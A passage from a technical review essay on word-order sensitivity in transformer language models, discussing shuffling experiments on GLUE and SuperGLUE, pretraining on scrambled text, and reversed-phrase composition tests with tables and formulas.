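- SST-2: is this film review positive or negative?
- QNLI: does this passage contain the answer to the question?

### Shuffling one sentence at a time

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) on each task with normal text. They then kept only the test examples that the model answered correctly, and dropped examples from the larger class until both answers were equally common. This selection removed about a third of the data. In each remaining example they shuffled only one sentence. In QNLI, for instance, they shuffled the question but not the passage.

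Every model therefore starts at 100 percent, and the question is how far it falls. The word-order sensitivity score puts the fall on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s=\frac{100-p}{100-b}$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling and $b$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50 percent with two balanced answers. A bag-of-words model gives the same answers after shuffling, so $s=0$. For RTE, $p$ is 75.69, so $s=24.31/50=0.49$. For QNLI, $p$ is 89.42, so $s=10.58/50=0.21$. For CoLA, $p$ is 50.69, so $s=49.31/50=0.99$.

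The table gives averages over the three models and ten random shuffles. The last column is for a milder change that swaps only two nouns.

| Task | Answers kept after shuffling (%) | Sensitivity $s$ | Answers kept after noun swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.69 | 0.99 | 71.75 |
| RTE | 75.69 | 0.49 | 85.86 |
| QQP | 83.19 | 0.34 | 86.90 |
| MRPC | 83.89 | 0.32 | 96.51 |
| SST-2 | 84.04 | 0.32 | 97.78 |
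| QNLI | 89.42 | 0.21 | 94.31 |

Outside CoLA, the models kept between 75 and 90 percent of their correct answers after shuffling. They kept more when Pham and colleagues shuffled blocks of two or three words, up to 95 percent on QNLI. Their average confidence hardly changed. In a seventh task, STS-B, the models rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Shuffling one of the two sentences lowered the correlation with human scores only from 89.67 to 87.80, and the spread of the models' scores stayed almost the same.

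In the sentence-pair tasks, a model can reject a scrambled sentence by giving the negative answer ("not a duplicate", "does not contain the answer"). If shuffling only turns positive answers into negative ones, the sensitivity score $s$ is the share of positive examples that the model rejects after shuffling. On that assumption, the models rejected about one in five scrambled questions in QNLI and about half of the scrambled hypotheses in RTE. So even on the least sensitive task, the models' behaviour is some way from bag-of-words.

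### Why CoLA comes out differently

On CoLA, accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent, because the scrambled sentences were scored against the labels of the originals. The models labelled nearly every scrambled sentence "unacceptable", with an average confidence of 95 percent. Half of the original sentences were acceptable, so about half of these answers counted as wrong. But a scrambled sentence is unacceptable English, so the models were right on almost all of them.

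The encoders, pretraining and fine-tuning recipe were the same for CoLA and QNLI, so the difference between their results comes from the task. As with entropy training and Forced Invalidation on MNLI, the models detect scrambled sentences once their training labels depend on word order. Working out who did what to whom is harder than detecting that a sentence is scrambled.

The noun swap comes closer to testing that harder ability, because it usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. Pham and colleagues turn "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" In another example, a RoBERTa model classified a passage about Apollo as answering "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" with a score of 0.99, although Phillips managed Apollo.

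A high percentage in the last column of the table doesn't always mean that a model is ignoring word order. Swapping two nouns in a film review seldom changes whether the review is favourable, so keeping 97.78 percent of the answers on SST-2 is correct. In QQP and QNLI, pairs that didn't match before the swap should still not match after it, so the evidence of insensitivity is in the matching pairs. If all the changed answers on QQP were in those pairs, the models still called about 74 percent of them duplicates after the swap. Some swaps don't change the meaning (as in "cats and dogs"), so the true error rate is somewhat lower than that.

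### What the models match instead

If order contributes so little, the answers must come from the words themselves. Pham and colleagues looked for the responsible words using LIME, which hides random subsets of the words in an input and estimates how much each word raises the model's confidence in its answer. They computed these scores for RoBERTa before and after shuffling. The average importance of a word fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but changed by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks.

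They infer that fine-tuning on these tasks makes a word's contextual embedding much less dependent on context. This inference goes beyond the data, since LIME measures a word's effect on the answer, not its embedding. They also used only examples that the model still got right in five different shuffles, so the stable importance scores are partly a result of that selection.

Shuffling matters less for sentiment because a single word, such as "thrilling", often indicates the sentiment wherever it stands in the sentence. In SST-2, the most important word in each review appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative words 57 percent of the time. When that word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4 percent of the time.

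For pairs of sentences, the words they share are the useful clue. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called attention heads, and RoBERTa-base has 144 in total. Pham and colleagues found 15 that connect a word in the QNLI question to the same or a similar word in the passage, such as "manage" to "managed". Three of these did 87 percent of the matching, and the same three did between 76 and 89 percent of it on QQP, RTE and MRPC. The models for these tasks all started from the same pretrained RoBERTa, so the matching heads probably come from pretraining.

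Switching off the 15 matching heads lowered accuracy on the 5,000 selected QNLI examples from 100 to 75.54 percent, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 96.96 percent. This is stronger evidence than the LIME scores because it comes from intervening in the network. The mechanism it identifies would work just as well on scrambled text.

Gupta and colleagues' shuffle, which left 79 percent of RoBERTa-base's MNLI answers unchanged, left 81.1 percent unchanged on SNLI, 88.4 on QQP, 80.4 on MRPC and 84.8 on SST-2. They call this share agreement. Unlike Pham and colleagues' figures, it includes examples that the model originally got wrong. Sorting the words alphabetically gave nearly the same figures.

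They also tested word matching. For each MNLI premise, they made a false hypothesis by putting the premise's words in alphabetical order, and the model answered "entailment" 90.5 percent of the time. In MRPC, replacing one sentence with a single important word from the other made the model label the pair as paraphrases every time. Deleting words changed more answers than moving them. On MNLI, only 69.4 percent of the model's answers stayed the same when they deleted the half of the words least important to its predictions.

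The type of network made little difference. Averaged over the kinds of damage, agreement on MNLI ranged from 67.1 percent for BERT-base to 75.8 percent for a recurrent network, which has to read words in sequence. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller ones. These results again suggest that the training data is the cause. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples, it scored 91.97 percent on normal SST-2 reviews, compared with 94.04 percent after normal training.

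Pham and colleagues tested whether making a model more sensitive to word order improves its accuracy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, and then fine-tuned it on each task. The sensitivity score rose from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE and from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI. Average accuracy on normal RTE examples rose from 72.20 to 73.21 percent, while the gains on QQP, MRPC and QNLI were below 0.15 points and accuracy on SST-2 fell by 0.28 points. Pham and colleagues present this as an improvement, but because accuracy changed so little when sensitivity nearly doubled, the results are better evidence that using word order seldom helps on these tasks.

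### Pretraining on shuffled text

All the models so far had read normal English during pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis: Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch on scrambled text, then fine-tuned it on normal text. Koustuv Sinha also led the MNLI shuffling study.

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A model can learn a lot just from which words occur together. Shuffling the words within a sentence preserves this information but destroys the syntax. If pretraining worked mainly by teaching syntax, a model pretrained on shuffled sentences should do badly.

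The training text was 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia. Sinha and colleagues randomly shuffled each sentence once so that no word kept its place. For three other versions, they joined words into blocks of two, three or four, then shuffled the blocks together with any leftover words. With blocks of four, a six-word sentence becomes one block and two single words.

They trained several models for comparison. One was trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency, which removed information about both word order and which words occur together. Another was trained on normal text but had no position vectors, which makes it a bag-of-words model. A third had no pretraining. The table shows accuracy in percent after fine-tuning. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words, so word matching alone should fail.

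| Pretraining | QNLI | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 92.5 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Blocks of four shuffled | 91.7 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Single words shuffled | 89.1 | 68.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Random words by frequency | 66.9 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Normal order, no position vectors | 77.6 | 54.8 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
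| None | 62.2 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), pretraining on text with single words shuffled lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, while pretraining on random words lowered them by 18. So most of the benefit of pretraining on these tasks comes from which words occur together. The CoLA score fell further, from 52.5 to 31.1 on a correlation scale where 0 is chance, but the normal model's score varied by 21 points between runs, so the size of that fall is uncertain. The paper's first draft attributed the success of masked language models "almost entirely" to word co-occurrence. The final version changed this to "mostly", which fits the results better.

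The PAWS result is surprising. Many of the answers depend on word order, yet a model that had never read an ordered sentence before fine-tuning reached 89.7 percent. The model may have learned to use order from the PAWS training data, or the task may not need order after all. Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the fine-tuning data as well. Accuracy barely changed on QQP and QNLI but dropped clearly on PAWS, RTE and CoLA, including for the models pretrained on shuffled text. Fine-tuning had therefore taught those models to use word order where the task required it.

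Fine-tuning does not undo all the effects of pretraining on shuffled text, because it does not change the model's knowledge of ordinary English sentences. Before any fine-tuning, Sinha and colleagues masked a verb and compared the probabilities of its correct and incorrect forms, such as singular and plural. The gap was largest for the model with normal pretraining. Among the shuffled models, it grew with the size of the shuffled blocks. A small classifier trained on the frozen models' vectors to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped scored 81.8 percent with normal pretraining and 58.4 percent with shuffled words.

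The shuffled model did better on other tests of syntax, which Sinha and colleagues took as a warning about the tests. They trained a classifier, called a probe, to recover a sentence's dependency tree, the set of links from each word to the word it depends on. The probe found 87.0 percent of the links in newspaper text using the normal model's vectors and 79.4 percent using the shuffled model's. But it found 80.1 percent using vectors from the model trained on random words, which cannot have learned any syntax, so the probe must have learned much of the parsing itself.

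Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, tested the same shuffled RoBERTa with a more restricted probe, which can only stretch and rotate the vectors so that the distances between words match their distances in the tree. The probe recovered 9.3 percent of the links from the shuffled model and 81.5 percent from BERT-base. A tree drawn at random over $n$ words contains any given link with probability $2/n$, so 9.3 percent is roughly chance for sentences of 20 to 25 words.

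The drop is striking, but it may overstate the effect of shuffling. Many grammatical links in English join neighbouring words, so connecting each word to the next would find far more than 9 percent of them. The probe therefore failed to detect even word position, which other researchers did find in the same model. The comparison was also with BERT-base, and a RoBERTa with normal pretraining on the same text would have been a closer match.

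### How order gets through the shuffle

In the table of pretraining results, the model trained on shuffled text did far better than the model that had no position vectors but was trained on normal sentences, even on tasks where word order hardly matters. It is puzzling that position vectors should help a model whose training text has no meaningful positions.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, argue that the shuffled text still contained some information about word order. They found three ways this information could remain after shuffling.

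Models pretrained on shuffled text can still learn something about word order, mainly because of when the words were shuffled. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces before reading them, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step. If "typesetting" becomes "types" and "etting", the two pieces stay next to each other in the right order wherever the word lands. A masked piece is much easier to predict from its neighbours, so the model learns that neighbouring positions belong together. To check this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences. The learned position vectors showed the same banded pattern as in the full-size models when they shuffled the words before splitting, but the bands disappeared when they shuffled the pieces afterwards.

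This may also explain the puzzle. A model without positions receives unordered word pieces and cannot reliably reassemble rare words, which would hurt it on any task.

Short sentences also keep some of their word order after shuffling. A three-word sentence has only two orders in which every word moves. "Dogs bite men" can become "bite men dogs" or "men dogs bite", and each keeps one original pair of neighbours. Longer sentences lose more of their pairs, but many still survive across a large corpus.

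The last source is sentence length, which matters even if the shuffle comes after the splitting. Some words are more common in short sentences, such as "thank", which mostly appears in phrases like "thank you". High positions exist only in long sentences, so they have a different mix of words from low positions, and the model can learn from this that positions differ. Ravishankar and colleagues confirmed this with two artificial corpora of randomly drawn words. The position vectors showed a pattern when short and long sentences drew from different word frequencies, but not when every sentence drew from the same frequencies.

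Ravishankar and colleagues fed normal sentences to the frozen models and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4 percent of the time for the normal model, 71.8 percent for the shuffled one and 50.2 percent for the one without positions. They conclude that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original order. But the sentences were in normal order when the models read them, and each word's position vector already encodes its place in the sentence. The result therefore shows that the shuffled model passes this information on to its last layer, not that it has learned which orders are normal in English.

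Position information is still important during pretraining, because fine-tuning has to build on it. Ravishankar and colleagues added new position vectors to the model that lacked them, then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. Only MNLI improved, and adding random noise to the model also gave a small gain there. Even several hundred thousand examples of one task seem to be too few to teach a model how to use positions.

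Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, trained a transformer from scratch on GLUE tasks and found that removing its position vectors changed its score by only about two points in either direction. So pretraining on shuffled text teaches a model to handle positions, and fine-tuning can then teach it which orders matter for the task.

### Tasks on which shuffled pretraining costs more

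Ravishankar and colleagues also object to the choice of tasks. They fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for ReCoRD and MultiRC, which use F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong answers.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Words shuffled | No position vectors |
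|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| CommitmentBank (is the speaker committed to a claim?) | 87.4 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

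The shuffled model lost less than two points on COPA and MultiRC, similar to its losses on GLUE. On the other six SuperGLUE tasks, it lost about 7.5 points on average. On WSC, it did no better than the model without position information.

The pronoun puzzles show why order should matter. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" refers to Sid. Working that out requires knowing that Sid did the explaining, which is clear only from the word order. Matching words or topics doesn't help, because Sid and Mark are otherwise equally good candidates.

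WinoGrande and ReCoRD both showed large losses, and both had been filtered to remove items that a model could solve from superficial cues. Ravishankar and colleagues think this filtering forces models to rely more on word order. That is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of whole datasets that also differ in size and difficulty. The normal model got only 62.9 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50, so there is little room to measure a loss.

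The reply therefore accepts the GLUE result but narrows what it means. Pretraining on shuffled words lowers performance slightly on tasks that rarely need word order and more on tasks that need it, and fine-tuning makes up only part of the difference. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found the GLUE pattern again on word analogies, with only slight differences between models pretrained on normal and shuffled text and a large drop for the model without position information.

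### Local order and global order

A random shuffle changes both which words are next to each other and where each word is in the sentence. Several results above suggest that a word's neighbours matter more than its position. In Pham and colleagues' tests, models kept more of their answers when blocks of three words stayed together. Models pretrained on shuffled text that kept blocks of four words together scored, on average, within 1.3 points of models pretrained on normal text.

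Clouâtre and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of order by measuring each. For global order they used the average distance that characters move, as a share of the length $k$ of the text:

$$\text{IDC}=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\,p'(j)-p(j)\,\right|$$

where $p(j)$ and $p'(j)$ are the positions of character $j$ before and after. An untouched text scores 0 and a fully reversed one 0.5. For local order they used chrF-2, the overlap between the two texts in pairs of neighbouring characters, which is 1 for an untouched text.

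Their examples show how the two measures can come apart:

- "The scholar is typesetting" with its words shuffled becomes "scholar typesetting is The". IDC is 0.29 and chrF-2 is 0.92, so the characters have travelled far and the local structure is nearly whole.
- With neighbouring characters flipped, it becomes "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig". IDC is only 0.04, but chrF-2 drops to 0.32.

They applied 50 variations of such changes to words, word pieces and characters, and tested several kinds of network on the altered GLUE data. Performance correlated strongly with chrF-2 and only weakly with IDC. For example, shuffling all the word pieces in a text and flipping a tenth of its neighbouring characters gave about the same chrF-2 and about the same GLUE score, though the shuffling moved the pieces much further.

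Flipping characters also produces strings that aren't in a model's vocabulary, which has an entry for "scholar" but none for "cshlori". Clouâtre and colleagues therefore repeated the test with networks that take single characters as input and have no such vocabulary, and the relationship remained.

This result is weaker evidence about word order than its name suggests. In "The scholar is typesetting.", counting the spaces and the full stop, 19 of the 26 pairs of neighbouring characters lie inside words, so shuffling the words leaves them intact. Local structure measured this way is mainly spelling. The finding is that models need recognisable words but can often do without their order. Clouâtre and colleagues themselves conclude that much of GLUE could be solved from the set of words alone. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) extended the character-based measures beyond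 English and reached the conclusion in its title.

The block experiments are better evidence about order between words. People show a similar pattern. Ravishankar and colleagues cite a study by Mollica and colleagues (2020) that recorded activity in the brain's language regions. Scrambled sentences produced about as strong a response as normal ones when related words stayed close together. When the scrambling moved related words far apart, the response fell to the level produced by a list of unconnected words.

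### Shuffling without fine-tuning

Fine-tuned classifiers are tested on one narrow task, so studies of shuffling should also cover the task that encoders learn in pretraining. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, masked one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each of about 300 sentences per language and had two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, restore it without fine-tuning. In English, mBERT restored 21.9 percent of the words in normal sentences, 12.3 percent when the content words were shuffled among themselves, and 1.6 percent after a full shuffle. XLM-R's accuracy fell from 30.3 percent to 0.6 percent after a full shuffle.

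Accuracy fell just as sharply in Russian, where word endings mark who does what and word order is freer, with XLM-R dropping from 29.3 to 1.3 percent. Only the exact word counted as correct, but even with five guesses, neither model scored above 7 percent in any language after a full shuffle.

These are the same kind of encoders that keep most of their GLUE answers on scrambled input. The two tasks need different things. Whether a review is positive depends on a few words, while the missing word in "the scientist ___ the books yesterday" depends heavily on what stands around the gap, and a shuffle moves the gap too. (It also makes the sentence ungrammatical, and Feldman and colleagues point out that their test cannot separate that effect from the loss of order.)

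The contrast between tasks reappears in newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled the words in these models' worked solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and had models extract the final answer. They got between 62 and 90 percent right, but below 3 percent when random words replaced the originals. The open model OLMo scored about 78 percent on the scrambled solutions both with pretraining alone and with further training, so the tolerance was already there after pretraining. But extracting an answer from a finished solution is an easy test of reading, because the scrambled text probably still contains the answer.

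## Two-word phrases with the same words in reverse order

The shuffling studies looked at models' answers, while Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, looked at the vectors inside the models. This is the other study that Li and colleagues cite for the claim that models are insensitive to word order. Yu and Ettinger asked whether transformers combine word meanings into phrase meanings, which is called composition. "Law school" and "school law" have the same words, but the first is a place and the second is a body of rules, so a model that composes meanings should represent them differently.

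### Comparing vectors with human ratings

The human ratings came from an existing dataset, BiRD (Asaadi, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, 2019, *Big BiRD*). Raters saw four pairs of expressions at a time and chose the most closely related pair and the least closely related pair. A pair's score is the share of times people chose it as most related minus the share of times they chose it as least related, rescaled to 0–1. BiRD has 3,345 pairs. About half contain a two-word phrase and a single word, such as "average person" and "country", which scored 0.255. The rest contain two phrases.

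Yu and Ettinger ran these expressions through the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa, all without fine-tuning. A transformer produces one vector per token and none for the phrase as a whole, so they tried five candidates at every layer:

- the average of the vectors of the phrase's words
- the average of all vectors in the input, including those of special markers
- the vector of the last word, which in an English noun phrase is usually the head, the word that the other one modifies
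- the vector of a special marker that researchers often use to represent the whole input
- the vector of another marker, which separates sentences

For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two phrase vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They then correlated these similarities with the human scores.

On all 3,345 pairs, the two kinds of average matched people's judgments best. But a method can match those judgments without composition. Asaadi and colleagues had reached a correlation of 0.60 on most of the dataset by adding fixed word vectors, which ignores word order.

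Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the test on the 410 pairs in which the second phrase is the first one reversed. People gave "law school" and "school law" a score of 0.382, "arms control" and "control arms" 0.473, and "adult female" and "female adult" 0.812. A bag-of-words model gives both phrases in a pair the same vector, so its cosines are all 1. A constant can't correlate with the human scores, so any real correlation on these pairs has to involve word order.

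The correlations dropped sharply for all five models, often to about zero. The averages no longer did best, and the whole-input marker in the later layers of RoBERTa and DistilBERT did comparatively well. BERT's highest correlation across all layers and kinds of vector was about 0.2.

Yu and Ettinger also tested the phrases in sentences. For each pair, they found a Wikipedia sentence containing the first phrase and replaced that phrase with the second. Correlations on the reversed pairs rose, most for XLM-RoBERTa, but all stayed below 0.3. Some of that gain may not reflect phrase meaning. As Yu and Ettinger acknowledge, the second phrase often doesn't fit the sentence, and the bad fit may itself help a model distinguish similar phrases from dissimilar ones.

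The test measures whether reversing a phrase changes its vector in the way that it changes meaning for people, so a model can be sensitive to word order and still have a correlation near zero. For example, a model with a cosine of 0.8 for "law school" and "school law" but 0.5 for "adult female" and "female adult" would be very sensitive to order but would have the human ratings backwards.

### Paraphrases and the meaning of "ran"

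Cosine similarity might be too crude to pick up phrase meaning, so Yu and Ettinger also trained a small neural network to decide from two phrase vectors whether the phrases were paraphrases. The positive examples came from PPDB, a large paraphrase database, and the negatives were phrases drawn at random from it. On 13,050 pairs with varying word overlap, accuracy was above 90 percent. They then built a set of 11,770 pairs in which the two phrases shared exactly half of their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" appears with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. On this set, accuracy fell to slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the best result with sentence context was about 60 percent.

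Yu and Ettinger take this as further evidence that the vectors contain little phrase meaning beyond that of the individual words. But it is weak evidence about word order, because no words in these pairs are reordered. A bag-of-words model with good word vectors could classify the example correctly, since "communication" is closer in meaning to "telecommunications" than to "data". The low accuracy may also be partly due to the classifier, which had to learn how to compare two long vectors from fewer than 9,000 training pairs.

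In a third test, from the psychologist Walter Kintsch, the sense of a verb depends on its subject. The vector for "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and the reverse should hold for "color ran". The models did well on this test, and in BERT and DistilBERT even the vector for "ran" alone moved towards the right sense.

That shows that the subject affects the verb's vector, but not that the model composes the two words' meanings. "Horse" is already related to "gallop", so averaging the vectors for "horse" and "ran", which ignores word order, would probably give the right answer. Yu and Ettinger point out that the results resemble those on the full datasets, where word overlap helps, and that this test may have the same weakness. It has only four verbs with two phrases each, too few for them to filter as they had filtered BiRD.

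### A narrower range of human scores

The scores people gave the reversed pairs also vary less than those for the rest of BiRD, a difference Yu and Ettinger do not discuss. The table shows the average and standard deviation that Asaadi and colleagues report for each kind of pair.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed phrase | 410 | 0.669 | 0.118 |
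| Synonym | 88 | 0.640 | 0.194 |
| More general or more specific term | 269 | 0.550 | 0.177 |
| Part and whole | 37 | 0.453 | 0.193 |
| Shared a French translation | 2,541 | 0.463 | 0.189 |

Reversed phrases have the highest average rating, above dictionary synonyms, partly because Asaadi and colleagues included only pairs in which both orders are noun phrases that occur regularly in Wikipedia. This favours pairs like "adult female" and "female adult". The researchers also told raters to consider the closest meanings when an expression had several. A high cosine is therefore correct for many of these pairs.

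A narrow range of scores lowers any correlation, because the same amount of error is larger relative to the differences that a model has to detect. If the relation between human scores and cosines stays the same and only the spread of the human scores shrinks, by a factor $u$, a correlation $r$ becomes

$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Pooling the rows of the table gives a standard deviation of about 0.195 for BiRD as a whole, so $u=0.118/0.195\approx0.6$. A correlation of 0.6 on the full set would shrink to about 0.41, and one of 0.45 to about 0.29. The narrower range can therefore explain a good part of the drop, but it can't reduce a strong correlation to zero.

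### What a single vector leaves out

Averaging is a more serious problem, and it is again a point that Yu and Ettinger do not raise. Imagine a model that marks the role of each word perfectly, by adding a vector $m$ to the modifier and a vector $h$ to the head. The averages for "law school" (left) and "school law" (right) are

$$\frac{(\text{law}+m)+(\text{school}+h)}{2}=\frac{(\text{school}+m)+(\text{law}+h)}{2}$$

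A two-word phrase and its reversal can have identical average word vectors even when the separate vectors show exactly which word modifies which. This happens if a model simply adds position vectors to the word vectors, because both averages then include the same two position vectors. In real transformers, attention also mixes the words, so the averages in later layers do differ. But an average can still hide order information that the separate vectors contain, so a near-zero correlation for averages is compatible with a model that represents order well.

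The last-word vector has a different flaw. On a reversed pair, the cosine compares "school" in "law school" with "law" in "school law", so it depends largely on how similar the two words are. Yu and Ettinger found that the whole-input marker represents phrases poorly, except in DistilBERT's final layer.

Later work on sentence vectors raises similar doubts about cosine. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compares averaged vectors with special-marker vectors in four models of the BERT family, and argues that cosine need not reflect what the vectors encode. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) warns that cosine reduces a comparison to one number and can miss a local change. Yu and Ettinger meant their classifier to guard against this kind of problem, but its phrase pairs don't test word order.

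Yu and Ettinger point out that two-word phrases are unusual inputs for these models, which is why they added the sentence condition. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, measured how much the lack of a sentence can matter. They used human ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much the meanings of 628 compounds depend on their second part. "Handgun" scores 8.13, because a handgun is a kind of gun. They estimated the same quantity from BERT's vectors as $5(R-L)+5$, where $R$ and $L$ are the cosines between the compound and its right and left parts. With isolated words, the correlation with the human ratings was at best 0.39 for BERT-base and 0.25 for BERT-large. When they averaged each word's vectors over up to 100 Wikipedia sentences, it rose to 0.56 and 0.59.

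Newer models can have the same difficulty. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that isolated words may be unlike anything in the training data of models built to produce text embeddings, and that putting the word in a short prompt improves its vector. Larger models don't necessarily do better. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters did poorly on isolated words, while one with 110 million did well.

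Buijtelaar and Pezzelle also reversed their compounds, turning "wartime" into "timewar", and compared the new estimates with the ratings of the original words. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.11, when it would have stayed the same if BERT ignored order. They take this as a sign that BERT represents the relation between the parts. Some of the fall may have another cause, since BERT probably has a single token for a familiar word like "wartime" but has to split "timewar" into pieces. Still, the experiment is evidence that BERT is sensitive to order in inputs as short as Yu and Ettinger's.

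### From phrases to sentences

Yu and Ettinger concluded that the phrase vectors mostly reflect which words a phrase contains and show few signs of subtler composition. Li and colleagues cite the study for a broader claim about the meaning of sentences. The study has no NLI task and does not compare whole sentences in different orders. It uses sentences only as context for a two-word phrase, and none of its tests reverses who did what to whom. Yu and Ettinger predicted that models would show matching weaknesses in practical tasks, but they left that for others to test.

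The results also don't show that the models can't use order. With 410 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.1 in either direction. The best correlations, between 0.2 and 0.3, are therefore probably more than noise, even allowing for the many layers and vectors that Yu and Ettinger tried. In the reversed-phrase test, the single vectors seem to reflect the effect of order on meaning weakly, and in many layers not at all.

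### Fine-tuning for composition

Fine-tuning taught NLI classifiers to notice scrambled sentences, so it might also teach models to compose phrases. Yu and Ettinger (2021) tested this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* by fine-tuning the same five models on two datasets that seemed likely to help, then repeating the phrase tests. One dataset was the part of PAWS built from Quora questions, which has 11,988 training pairs with high word overlap. The other was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which labels the sentiment of 215,154 phrases of different lengths.

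In most of the models, training on PAWS slightly lowered the correlations on reversed pairs at many layers. Training on SST raised the correlations in some models, especially BERT, whose best correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.39. Most of that gain was in the whole-input marker at the fourth layer. RoBERTa got worse on the reversed pairs after training on either dataset, although it improved on the full set. Paraphrase accuracy stayed just above chance when word overlap was held fixed.

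The models had learned the PAWS paraphrase task itself, with accuracies from 80 percent for BERT to 91 percent for XLM-RoBERTa. Yu and Ettinger suspected that the models had used a shortcut. Many PAWS pairs were made by swapping words, and pairs whose words had moved only a short distance tended to be paraphrases. A simple classifier given only this distance, as a share of sentence length, reached 71 percent accuracy.

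That figure is hard to interpret because Yu and Ettinger do not report the score for always giving the more common label. If seven in ten pairs were non-paraphrases, always answering "no" would score about as well. A model that relied on the shortcut would still be using word order, but without learning how order affects meaning.

Training on SST changed BERT's vectors considerably, while training on PAWS barely changed them. To see which phrase lengths mattered, Yu and Ettinger trained BERT separately on SST phrases of each length from two to six words. Two-word phrases produced the largest gain of any single length, but the full mixture produced a larger one. Sentiment is only a small part of a phrase's meaning, and they suggest that labels covering more of that meaning could help more.

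### The same test on later models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2023) repeated the reversed-phrase test while developing a new architecture in *Towards Equipping Transformer with the Ability of Systematic Compositionality*. They fine-tuned the encoders on PAWS, used only the whole-input marker, and also had ChatGPT rate the pairs from 0 to 1. The middle column of the table applies the formula above to their results on the full set. It estimates what the reversed pairs would give if a model judged the effect of reversal as well as it judged relatedness in general.

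| Model | All BiRD pairs | Reversed pairs, estimated | Reversed pairs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The encoders fall well short of the estimate, in line with the original finding. Most of ChatGPT's drop, which Huang and colleagues describe as a plummet, could come from the narrower range of human scores, and the gap between 0.30 and 0.23 could easily arise by chance with 410 pairs. Their set-up may also have understated what ChatGPT could do, because they submitted 20 pairs at a time to work within a browser extension's daily limit for free users.

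Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?*, gave GPT-4-Turbo one pair at a time and asked for a rating from 0 to 100. With four worked examples in the prompt, it reached a correlation of 0.76 on nearly all of BiRD, compared with 0.45 for cosines of BERT vectors. They do not report the reversed pairs separately, so the higher correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement involves word order.

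In one example, GPT-4-Turbo correctly explained that an "access road" is a road leading to a main road or destination, while "road access" is the ability to reach or use a road. Its similarity rating barely reflected this difference. It rated the two phrases 95 out of 100, while people had rated them 0.684 out of 1.

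## Test items in which word order decides the answer

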